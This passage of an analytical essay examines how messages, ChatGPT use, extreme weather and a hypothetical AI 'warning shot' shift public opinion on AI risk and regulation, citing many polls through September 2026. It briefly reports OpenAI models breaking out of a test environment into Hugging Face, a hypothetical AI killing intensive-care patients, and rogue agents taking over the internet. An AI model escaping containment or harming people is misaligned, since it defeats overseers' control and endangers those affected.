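| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10 points |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8 points |

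These are large changes for a survey that took about half an hour, larger than the rise in support for political intervention after Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement. Support for limits on AI and belief that AI threatens humanity both fell after people successfully used AI to do something useful. The first is close to support for precautionary policy, and the second is close to belief in catastrophe.

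The experiment gave participants direct experience of AI but not of its dangers. Someone whom ChatGPT has just helped to write a polite email has a concrete image of AI as a helpful assistant. Familiarity with AI in daily life may therefore make people take its risks less seriously, contrary to what some campaigners hope.

ChatGPT users were more supportive of government-provided training, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly more in favour of job guarantees and unemployment benefits, although those two differences were only marginally significant. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that people who feel safe themselves may still worry about workers who are not. Another possible explanation is that one of the tasks was about basic income, so ChatGPT's assessment of the two texts may have made some people more sympathetic to state support. The journal version, *Rage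 against the machine?* (2025), makes a narrower claim in its abstract, that using AI strengthened support for policies that help people back into work.

The results may also be out of date, because the experiment took place when ChatGPT was new to most workplaces. All the participants already had accounts, though 23% said they never used them. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports the researchers' caution that people may feel more personally at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. A participant today might watch an AI agent finish a whole day's work and find it both impressive and alarming.

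In *Safety Nudges* (2026), researchers showed people warnings about risks while they used chatbots. Participants became less likely to think the chatbot's answers were consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots didn't change. As with the As-If stories about science funding, people's immediate experience changed much more than their general opinions.

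## What happens to opinion after people live through extreme weather

The experiments described so far gave people words, pictures or a short session with software. A flood or wildfire is a much stronger exposure because people experience it directly, where they live, and it can destroy their homes. If people don't support climate policy because climate change feels distant, those who have just seen a wildfire up close should support it more.

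Researchers can't randomly choose which towns burn, and fires tend to strike dry, wooded places, which differ from city centres in many ways, including how people vote. But when two similar valleys are equally dry, wind and luck largely determine which one burns, and whether it burns before or after an election. Researchers call a study that uses this chance variation a natural experiment.

### Comparing places that burned with places that didn't

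Researchers usually combine a before-and-after comparison with a comparison of two groups, because neither is enough by itself, as with the surveys about *The Day After*. Suppose support for a climate measure rises from 48% to 55% in towns near a fire, and from 50% to 52% in similar towns far from one. The estimated effect of the fire is the difference between the two changes, 7 − 2 = 5 percentage points. This estimate is right only if support would have changed equally in both sets of towns without the fire. As a further check, researchers can test whether the effect shrinks with distance from the fire, as it should if the fire caused it.

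Results also depend on how researchers measure exposure. Some ask people whether they have experienced extreme weather, while others use temperature records or lists of damage. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers. Of the 32 that relied on people's own reports, 27 found a link between experience and climate opinion. Papers that used measured weather had much less consistent results.

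People's existing opinions probably explain part of the gap. Several of the papers found that people who were already worried about climate change were more likely to think they had experienced its effects. Someone who thinks global warming is a hoax won't attribute a hot summer to it.

### Small effects that often fade

Some papers that used weather measurements found that people were more concerned about climate change after unusually hot days or weeks, but the effect was small and faded as the heat passed. The few that followed opinion over several years mostly found little or no change. Disasters had mixed effects. In New Jersey, people who had been through a hurricane gave more support to candidates who favoured climate action, but a flood in Boulder, Colorado, and a drought in the Midwest had no effect on opinion.

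*A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change perception* (Xia and colleagues, 2022) covered 302 studies with 351,378 observations and found a correlation of 0.098 between experiencing climate change and being aware of it. Experience therefore accounts for about 1% of the differences in awareness between people. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, 2016) combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries and found that values, ideology and political orientation predicted belief in climate change much better than experience of extreme weather did.

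These averages may hide a larger effect on the people who suffer most. *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion* (Howe, 2021) describes a study of ten American communities after disasters. People who reported personal harm were more supportive of climate policy, but people who reported only damage to their neighbourhood were not. Norwegians whose own household had flooded were more worried about climate change, while those who had only seen flooding nearby were not. In another Norwegian survey, however, people who reported experiencing extreme weather were less concerned than others.

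National surveys can easily miss an effect on people who have recently lost a home or been injured in extreme weather, because they include so few of them. If 1% of the population is in this group, a survey of 2,000 people will include about 20 of them, and probably fewer, since people who have just lost a home seldom fill in questionnaires. Howe therefore recommends following the same people over time, or matching each victim with a similar person who was not harmed.

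People can get used to even severe weather. Howe cites an analysis of American Twitter posts that found people commented on unusual temperatures at first, but soon stopped when the same temperatures kept returning. An AI incident that would shock people today might likewise attract little attention after a dozen similar ones.

### California's wildfires and ballot measures

The best evidence that a disaster can change political behaviour comes from California, where citizens vote directly on proposed laws. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) used the timing of fires and precinct results from 2002 to 2010 to estimate how wildfires affected votes on climate-related measures. These measures were costly, so a yes vote was stronger evidence of support than a survey answer.

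A recent wildfire raised support for these measures by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of it. The effect shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres. It was concentrated in Democratic areas and nearly zero in Republican-dominated ones.

A gain of 5 or 6 points in real votes is impressive compared with the message experiments, which mostly measured what people said minutes after the message. But few voters live that close to a fire. If, hypothetically, 2% of a state's voters did, a 6-point gain among them would add about 0.1 points to the statewide result.

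Hazlett and Mildenberger conclude that a disaster makes people more willing to act mainly where voters already believe in climate change. Their data are for areas, not individuals, so they can't show whether Republicans living in Democratic precincts also changed their votes. Still, the fires seem to have strengthened support where it already existed and added little elsewhere. The effect in Republican areas was near zero and not clearly negative, so the fires don't appear to have hardened opposition in the way terror management theory would predict.

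Politicians may respond in a similarly partisan way. Howe cites a study linking unusual local temperatures to more climate bills from Democratic state legislators, but not from Republicans. But Sam Rowan, a political scientist at Concordia University, told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that temperature shocks and natural disasters do not seem to have led to climate policy reforms at any level of government worldwide.

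### What people blame

In a British study that Howe describes, people who had been flooded saw climate change as a greater risk only if they thought it had caused the flooding. A homeowner who instead blames a blocked drain, the council that allowed building on a flood plain, or bad luck gets no reason from the flood to support a carbon tax.

*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Respondents said how much they thought climate change had increased the impact of droughts, heatwaves, wildfires, heavy rain, floods and storms in their own country, and rated their support for five climate policies on a three-point scale. The researchers then used a risk model to estimate the share of each country's population exposed to each of seven kinds of extreme weather in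 an average year.

People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more supportive of climate policy. For five of the seven kinds of event, exposure did not predict support. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in countries more exposed to heavy rain, but both links disappeared after the researchers controlled for countries' land area and general belief in climate change, while the link with blame remained.

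The finding about exposure is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. The analysis used about 47,000 respondents, but everyone in a country had the same exposure score, so it in effect compared 65 countries. With so few countries, researchers can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.34 or more between exposure and a country's average support. Nearly everyone in the study also lived in a country with frequent heatwaves and heavy rain, so exposure to those events varied little. The researchers also didn't know which respondents had been in a disaster, so their results can't rule out the effect of severe personal harm that Howe describes.

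The finding about blame is only a correlation. As Cologna and colleagues acknowledge, people who already support climate policy may be quicker to blame climate change for a storm. The survey also didn't ask individuals whether they believed in climate change, so blame may partly measure belief, as felt distance did in the Australian surveys by Wang and colleagues.

When researchers told people that climate change had made the heatwaves or floods of 2023 more likely, the share who believed it was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points higher than in the control group. Worry about climate change also rose, but the effect on policy support was limited.

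Even among Cologna and colleagues' respondents who saw little connection between climate change and extreme weather, support for climate policy was higher in countries with more droughts, floods and wildfires. But exposure to heatwaves and tropical cyclones was more strongly linked to support among people who blamed climate change. The researchers had not expected the first result, and suggest that people who face floods or fires may turn to local remedies, such as flood defences or controlled burning.

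Someone who blames a drought on climate change can still reject a particular climate policy. In the same survey, 82% of people very much supported protecting forests and land, while 22% very much supported higher taxes on carbon-intensive foods such as beef. Support for a policy after a disaster therefore depends on both what people think caused the event and whether they think the policy would address that cause.

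### Would an AI disaster win support for regulation?

AI safety advocates often use the term "warning shot" for a disaster that is serious enough to alarm people but too small to be a catastrophe. Many expect strict rules to become politically possible only after one. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said he would support much stronger regulation if there were clearer evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

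Evidence from other technologies is somewhat encouraging. The research group AI Impacts collects events that activists used to rally public support and press policymakers to act, and that shaped an industry's rules for decades. But this collection can't show how often disasters change nothing, because it includes only those that changed policy. The weather studies include many disasters that had no effect.

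The first obstacle is that people may blame a disaster on the wrong cause. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it decides that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time, with one reporting a power cut and another a faulty software update, while some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore concludes that people will recognise a warning only if campaigners have already taught them what it would mean. This is her argument rather than a research finding, but the California results fit it.

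An AI disaster could also be easier to blame on AI than a flood is to blame on climate change. Floods happened long before climate change, so scientists can usually say only that warming made one more likely or more severe. If an AI system switched off ventilators, its records might show exactly what it did. But this depends on the kind of disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that nobody has settled where COVID-19 came from, and that a virus designed with AI's help might look natural. A company could also conceal records showing that someone had misused its model. Cyberattacks may be easier to trace to AI, since investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by how fast it works.

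Even people who blame AI may not want less of it. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Nate Soares's book, gives a hypothetical example in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon and AI companies argue that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. After a cyberattack, the obvious remedy might be AI that defends networks, and if a hostile country was responsible, the public might direct its anger at that country. These responses are the AI equivalents of controlled burning, because they address the event without limiting the development of more powerful systems.

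Fear alone might not slow the companies down either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which each developer chooses between going first and letting a rival go first. A disaster would hurt it equally in both cases, so learning that disasters are worse than it thought doesn't change its choice. If it believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, the news may even make it hurry. Suppose a company puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it goes first and 20% if its rival does. If it estimates the harm at 100, going first reduces its expected loss from 20 to 10. If a warning doubles that estimate, going first reduces the loss from 40 to 20, which is a stronger reason to race. A warning would help only if it led governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers liable for the damage.

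Voters might not demand a safety law after an AI disaster, because most of them would learn about it from the news. In California, people who lived more than 15 kilometres from a fire barely changed their votes, although many must have seen it on television. An AI disaster might affect voters more because it would be new, while Californians had seen many fires. It might also suggest a more direct remedy, because a safety law could require tests for the fault that caused the disaster, while a climate measure can't stop next summer's fires.

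People's opinions on AI may also be less settled than their opinions on climate change, so a disaster could persuade more of them. A real incident did make catastrophe seem more plausible to the Engagious focus groups, but a script explained what the incident meant. After a disaster, companies, politicians and foreign governments would offer competing explanations.

For a disaster to raise support for regulation, voters would have to hear about it, blame AI before another explanation took hold, and conclude that AI needs limits. If, to use invented numbers, 90% of voters hear about it, half of those blame AI, and half of those who blame AI want limits rather than just better AI, then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives about 22% of voters who blame AI and want limits. If half of them already wanted limits before the disaster, the gain is 11 points. If only a fifth of those who hear about it blame AI, the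 gain is less than 5 points, and it would be smaller still if the disaster made some voters want their own country to build AI faster. A workable law would also have to be ready while the public was still paying attention.

We can't work out from the weather evidence how much an AI disaster would change support, because that depends on what the disaster is, who is responsible and who explains it first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists as an open question how a warning shot could lead to useful change, and suggests studying historical cases.

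*Warning shots*, from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that such comparisons are misleading and that no disaster is necessary. In its view, politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen because their own lives weren't at stake, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Once they understood this, they would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. It points out that governments grasped the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, but those governments responded by building the bomb.

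## How near people already think AI is, and how much regulation they already want

A message can make powerful AI feel nearer only to people who think it is far off, and can win support for a law only from people who don't already support it. Polls taken up to August 2026, before that September's public warnings about AI, give an idea of how large these two groups were. Most of the polling took place in the United States, where both groups were smaller than campaigners might assume.

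### When people expect powerful AI

In autumn 2025, 49% of 2,000 American adults surveyed expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The survey defined expert-level AI as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best people at almost any mental work. The institute campaigns for regulation and published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

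Respondents may not have held these expectations before the survey. They first read a description of each kind of AI, which the polling firm Bryson Gillette reproduces in its full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The first description named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as working on expert-level AI. The second said that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. Someone with no idea when such AI would arrive could easily conclude from this that it would be soon. Respondents could also answer "already exists", so the 49% may include people who thought expert-level AI had already arrived.

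Americans expected powerful AI soon even before ChatGPT existed. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter on a survey published in 2019, reports the forecasts of 2,000 American adults. Their median estimate was a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2026, while AI researchers, using a stricter definition, had given a 50% chance by 2061.

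In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, Americans' median estimate was two years until AGI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) adds that the median was five years for both superintelligence and "human-level AI", which means much the same as AGI. These medians exclude people who said never. The gap between the estimates for AGI and human-level AI suggests that many respondents were guessing.

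The dates Americans give have stayed around 2025 to 2027 since the first of these surveys, so powerful AI seems closer largely because time has passed. Many experts expect it later. The median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is that by 2050 more than half of the institute's panel will agree that AGI exists. A campaigner who quoted that date would make AGI feel further away to many Americans.

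Swedes gave very different answers. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 people in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?*. About 72% thought AI would never do all types of jobs as well as humans. 66% thought superintelligence beyond human control would never come, and only 3% expected it within five years.

Swedes may be more sceptical, but the questions also differed. Swedish respondents first had to say whether each development would happen at all, and "all types of jobs" includes manual work such as plumbing. The researchers point out that wording changes experts' answers too. In one survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put full automation of every occupation at 2116. The Swedish answers also fit together poorly, since more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than machines that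 could do every job (28%).

### Soon, but not likely or personal

Expecting powerful AI soon doesn't make people feel that a catastrophe is likely. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans picked up to three causes of human extinction that they considered most likely. AI was chosen by 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid.

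More Americans expect AI to harm employment than worry about losing their own work to it. In summer 2026, 58% expected AI to harm employment over the next ten years, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. In the centre's spring survey, 29% worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, or about 41% when people who weren't working are excluded.

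Campaigners who name an early date are therefore trying to make AI risk feel closer in time, but time is the kind of distance Americans feel least. They feel more distance when judging how likely a catastrophe is and whether AI will harm them.

### How much regulation people already want

The Future of Life Institute's survey found that 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64% favoured an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. On superhuman AI, 30% wanted nobody ever to build it and roughly another third wanted it built only once scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, for a total of 64%. Just 5% wanted development as fast as possible.

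The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, with little difference between Democrats (82%) and Republicans (77%). Half of those aged 18 to 34 wanted the government to review advanced models before release, compared with 65% of all voters.

Concern has been high for several years. Pew Research Center (2026), which doesn't campaign on AI, has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the answers down by age:

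| Year | All adults more concerned than excited | Adults under 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% |

Almost all of the overall rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT spread in those months, and prominent researchers and executives also warned publicly about extinction, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from the product. Over the next three years AI became far more capable, but overall concern stayed where it was. Only young adults kept growing more worried. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, not about catastrophe.

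Concern can also fall. Gallup (2026) found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

The Annenberg surveys track change more closely because more than nine in ten respondents took part both times. Between spring and summer 2026, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, which is consistent with people responding to what is near them, though they can object to a nearby data centre without fearing AI.

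### How wording changes the answer

The clearest effect of wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's questions about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. With the ban described the same way both times, 63% chose it when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% did when the alternative was mandatory standards. Either figure alone would mislead. The 64% who supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey may likewise include many people who would prefer standards if asked to choose.

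Mentioning objections also seems to lower support. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Neither statement came with an objection. Support for government safety testing was 59% when the question included critics' warnings about government influence and slower American development. Support for a formal safety review, also presented with objections, was 65%. The policies differed as well as the wording, so the objections may account for only part of the gap.

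Support for regulation may fall more when the drawback is that China gets ahead. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) asked Americans whether the country should stay at the technological frontier or develop AI responsibly, even if that meant other countries, such as China, taking the lead. Staying at the frontier was more popular, by 43% to 35%. Two years later, the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between helping American companies develop AI quickly and reviewing advanced models for serious risks. Review was more popular, by 69% to 19%, but that option was not described as letting China get ahead. Opinion may also have shifted in the meantime, though not necessarily by enough to explain the difference.

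Poll results on extinction also depend on what the question asks. YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were about the possibility of AI wiping out humanity, and by March 2025, 37% of Americans said they were concerned. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny can honestly answer "very concerned", because the outcome would be terrible. In a 2026 poll by the magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters thought that extinction from AI was likely. The 16% who chose AI from YouGov's list were only comparing it with other causes. A campaign could truthfully quote any of the three figures, but they measure different beliefs.

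Changing a question's wording sometimes makes little difference. In 2023, YouGov asked about a six-month pause and told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter in favour, which might be expected to inflate support. When it then tested three versions, support was 58% with no background, 61% with the case for a pause and 60% with the arguments on both sides.

Some respondents will also agree with nearly anything. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavy regulation, their most popular approach. At least a few must therefore have supported both.

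### Do campaigners' polls exaggerate support?

The Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Institute and Seismic all want stricter rules, and a sponsor can choose questions that favour its cause. But pollsters with no such aim find similar majorities for more regulation in general. Annenberg found that 68% wanted more regulation and 8% thought there was already too much, which is close to the AI Policy Institute's 78% to 8%. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Support for specific measures can be even higher. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% want independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% want the federal government to be able to block a risky one.

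Campaigners' polls on superhuman AI, bans and pauses are harder to check because other pollsters seldom ask about these topics in the same detail. Independent polling is also less favourable to campaigners on some of the more difficult choices. A Fox News poll (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The AI Policy Institute found a smaller party difference on shared international standards, which 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans favoured. An international pause would depend on coordination between countries, so the party divide could matter more for a pause than for safety tests at home.

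### Wide support, low priority

Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

A year later, pollsters who don't campaign on AI got similar results. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of likely American voters named AI as the country's biggest issue and 4% put it first or second, compared with 46% for the cost of living. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important issue in their own words, and too few named AI for it to appear in the results, which listed climate at 1%.

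Support for many measures is already so high that a ceiling effect is likely. On the off switch, at most 14 points are left to gain, and some of the remaining people are firmly opposed. The room at the other end looks enormous, since 96% of voters don't put AI among their top two issues. But room isn't the same as ease. Suppose opinion follows a bell curve, and people say yes when they are above some cut-off. A message that moves everyone by 0.13 SD, about what the letter to a future generation achieved for climate policy, would then have these effects:

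| Question | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants an off switch for the most powerful AI | 86% | 89% |
| Prefers mandatory standards to no regulation | 78% | 82% |
| Supports government testing after hearing objections | 59% | 64% |
| Prefers a temporary ban to mandatory standards | 21% | 25% |
| Puts AI among the top two issues | 4% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that a message changes priorities as easily as opinions. That is optimistic, because AI can enter someone's top two priorities only by displacing another issue, often the cost of living. Still, one extra voter in a hundred who cares a great deal may help a campaign more than three who merely agree, since politicians have less reason to fear people who approve of a law but vote on other issues. The table also suggests that a message could increase support most for measures with stated costs, where opinion is more evenly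 divided.

Making extinction seem likely may not be enough to raise AI's priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters. Although 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% of all voters listed AI among their top two issues, and 25% both expected extinction and didn't list it. So about 7% of those who expected extinction listed AI (2 of 27 percentage points), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 of 73).

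Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This fits the idea that experience makes people want limits, although the poll can't show whether the voters who favoured those bans had any experience in those industries. Jain also compares AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, but the extent of the damage to Republicans became clear only after the ruling. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care as much about AI as they did about abortion.

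## Polls before and after the AI warnings of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, people who build the most powerful AI systems warned that the technology could do enormous damage within months, or kill everyone within a few years. These warnings strongly emphasized that the danger was near, and they filled the national news, whereas participants in Menon and Zhang's experiment had read a short text. Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the following weeks, and a few of their results can be compared with earlier ones.

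### A week of warnings

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, explained why he was leaving the AI industry. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes his claim that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The next day, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about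 things that wouldn't happen. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also resisted a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

The warnings made the danger seem closer in time. They probably also made it seem more likely, because the speakers knew the technology and could point to a real incident. During testing, OpenAI's models had broken out of their confined environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. A similar account had made catastrophe seem more plausible to the Engagious focus groups that summer. But the warnings did little to make the danger seem local or personal. Amodei described damage to the internet, which could have seemed remote to people who never think about servers.

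Unlike *The Day After*, Amodei's essay offered remedies, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and safety standards shared between countries. Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of the most advanced models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). In Witte's model, a frightening message works better when people believe in the remedy, so offering remedies should have made the warnings more effective.

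Distrust of the messengers may have weakened the warnings. In late September, 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's proposals would concentrate power in Anthropic. But while distrust could lead some people to dismiss a warning from a company that might profit from it, it could lead others to conclude that such companies need outside control.

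As with the film, there is no randomly chosen group that missed the news, so the best substitute is to compare answers to the same question asked shortly before and after the warnings.

### Three years of one question

The longest series comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI might cause the end of the human race. The table combines those who were very concerned and somewhat concerned.

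| Date | Concerned |
| --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The first figure comes from YouGov's survey of 20,810 adults, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the question that November, and MarketingProfs reported the late 2024 result, from 1,110 adults. The fall from 43% to 36% is unlikely to be due to chance. YouGov reported that concern rose again in spring 2025, more than a year before Coxon and Amodei spoke.

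Concern about extinction therefore moved by six or seven points at a time without the September warnings. A similar rise in autumn 2026 would be hard to distinguish from this usual variation unless YouGov had also asked the question in August.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the September figures with those from 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Unless moderates were less worried than conservatives, concern among all adults was probably above 44%. That would be higher than in June 2025, but not necessarily higher than in April 2023.

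Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, chance would very rarely produce a 19-point rise. But the rise could have happened at any time between 2023 and September 2026, and the warnings could have caused only the part that came in the last few days of that period. If, hypothetically, liberals had already reached 55% by August, the warnings could account for at most six of the 19 points.

In the early surveys, people in closer contact with AI seemed more worried about it. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In late 2024, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. But in the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT made people less likely to call AI a threat to humanity. The most likely explanation is that people who follow AI closely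 both use it more and hear more warnings about it.

### A party gap that opened before September

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more concerned about extinction than liberals. Several later polls show Democrats or liberals more worried than Republicans or conservatives, by widening margins:

| Poll | What people agreed with | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
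| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
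| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The first and fourth rows compare liberals with conservatives, and the others compare Democrats with Republicans. These groups overlap a good deal but aren't identical. The questions are also worded differently, and a phrase such as "very serious" may produce a wider gap between the parties than "concerned" does.

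The second row, from YouGov's survey about technology in general, is evidence that part of the gap existed months before the warnings. But respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons as well as AI.

The third and last rows come closest to a before-and-after comparison by party. YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans said in early summer that AI was advancing too quickly. After the warnings, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Although the overall figure was almost the same, the Democratic figure was five points higher in the second poll and the Republican figure was 12 points lower.

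This could be an artefact of comparing different pollsters. But if the AP-NORC question simply drew fewer "too quickly" answers, the Democratic figure should have been lower as well. Another possibility is that the phrase "in the U.S." in the AP-NORC question made Republicans think of competition with China.

Party leaders may also have influenced opinion. Trump dismissed the fears a day after Amodei's essay, in the two weeks before the AP-NORC interviews, and many Republicans may have followed him. That would resemble the split that terror management theory predicts, but thoughts of death would not be needed to explain it, because people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. The warnings may have had two opposite effects that roughly cancelled out in the average.

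The gap between liberals and conservatives supports the idea that opinions on AI catastrophe had not yet settled in 2023, but it also suggests they may be settling now, which would make them harder for campaigns to change. If worry about AI becomes part of being a liberal, later warnings may persuade fewer conservatives. The figure for conservatives stayed within a point of its 2023 level through three years of rapid AI progress.

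### What the first polls after the warnings found

Politico's poll came out first. About two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Common Dreams described this as fear in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) used a stronger word in the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

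Someone who calls a risk moderate isn't necessarily terrified, and a single poll can't establish the change that "now" implies. The closest earlier result is from 2023, when 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In the poll Jain reported, from just before the summer, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. Neither question matches Politico's. A person who thinks the chance is one in ten could reasonably say "moderate risk" to one pollster and "not likely" to another.

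At the end of September, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The 73% figure is far above any in YouGov's series, but Quinnipiac's wording is much softer, because an AI system can "potentially threaten" survival without ending the human race.

A British survey shows how much the softer wording may matter. In December 2025, nine months before the warnings, YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Britain isn't America, but this similar result is a reason to doubt that a figure like 73% depended on the September news.

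CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also worried about jobs but optimistic that AI would help science. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The warnings had been mainly about agents, so two weeks of such news had not made agents the greater concern, but it is not known how many people would have chosen them in August.

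### Looking for the same question before and after

In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated one question from March. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. If each poll had about 1,400 respondents, the confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two, or slightly wider after accounting for sample weighting. A large rise is therefore very unlikely.

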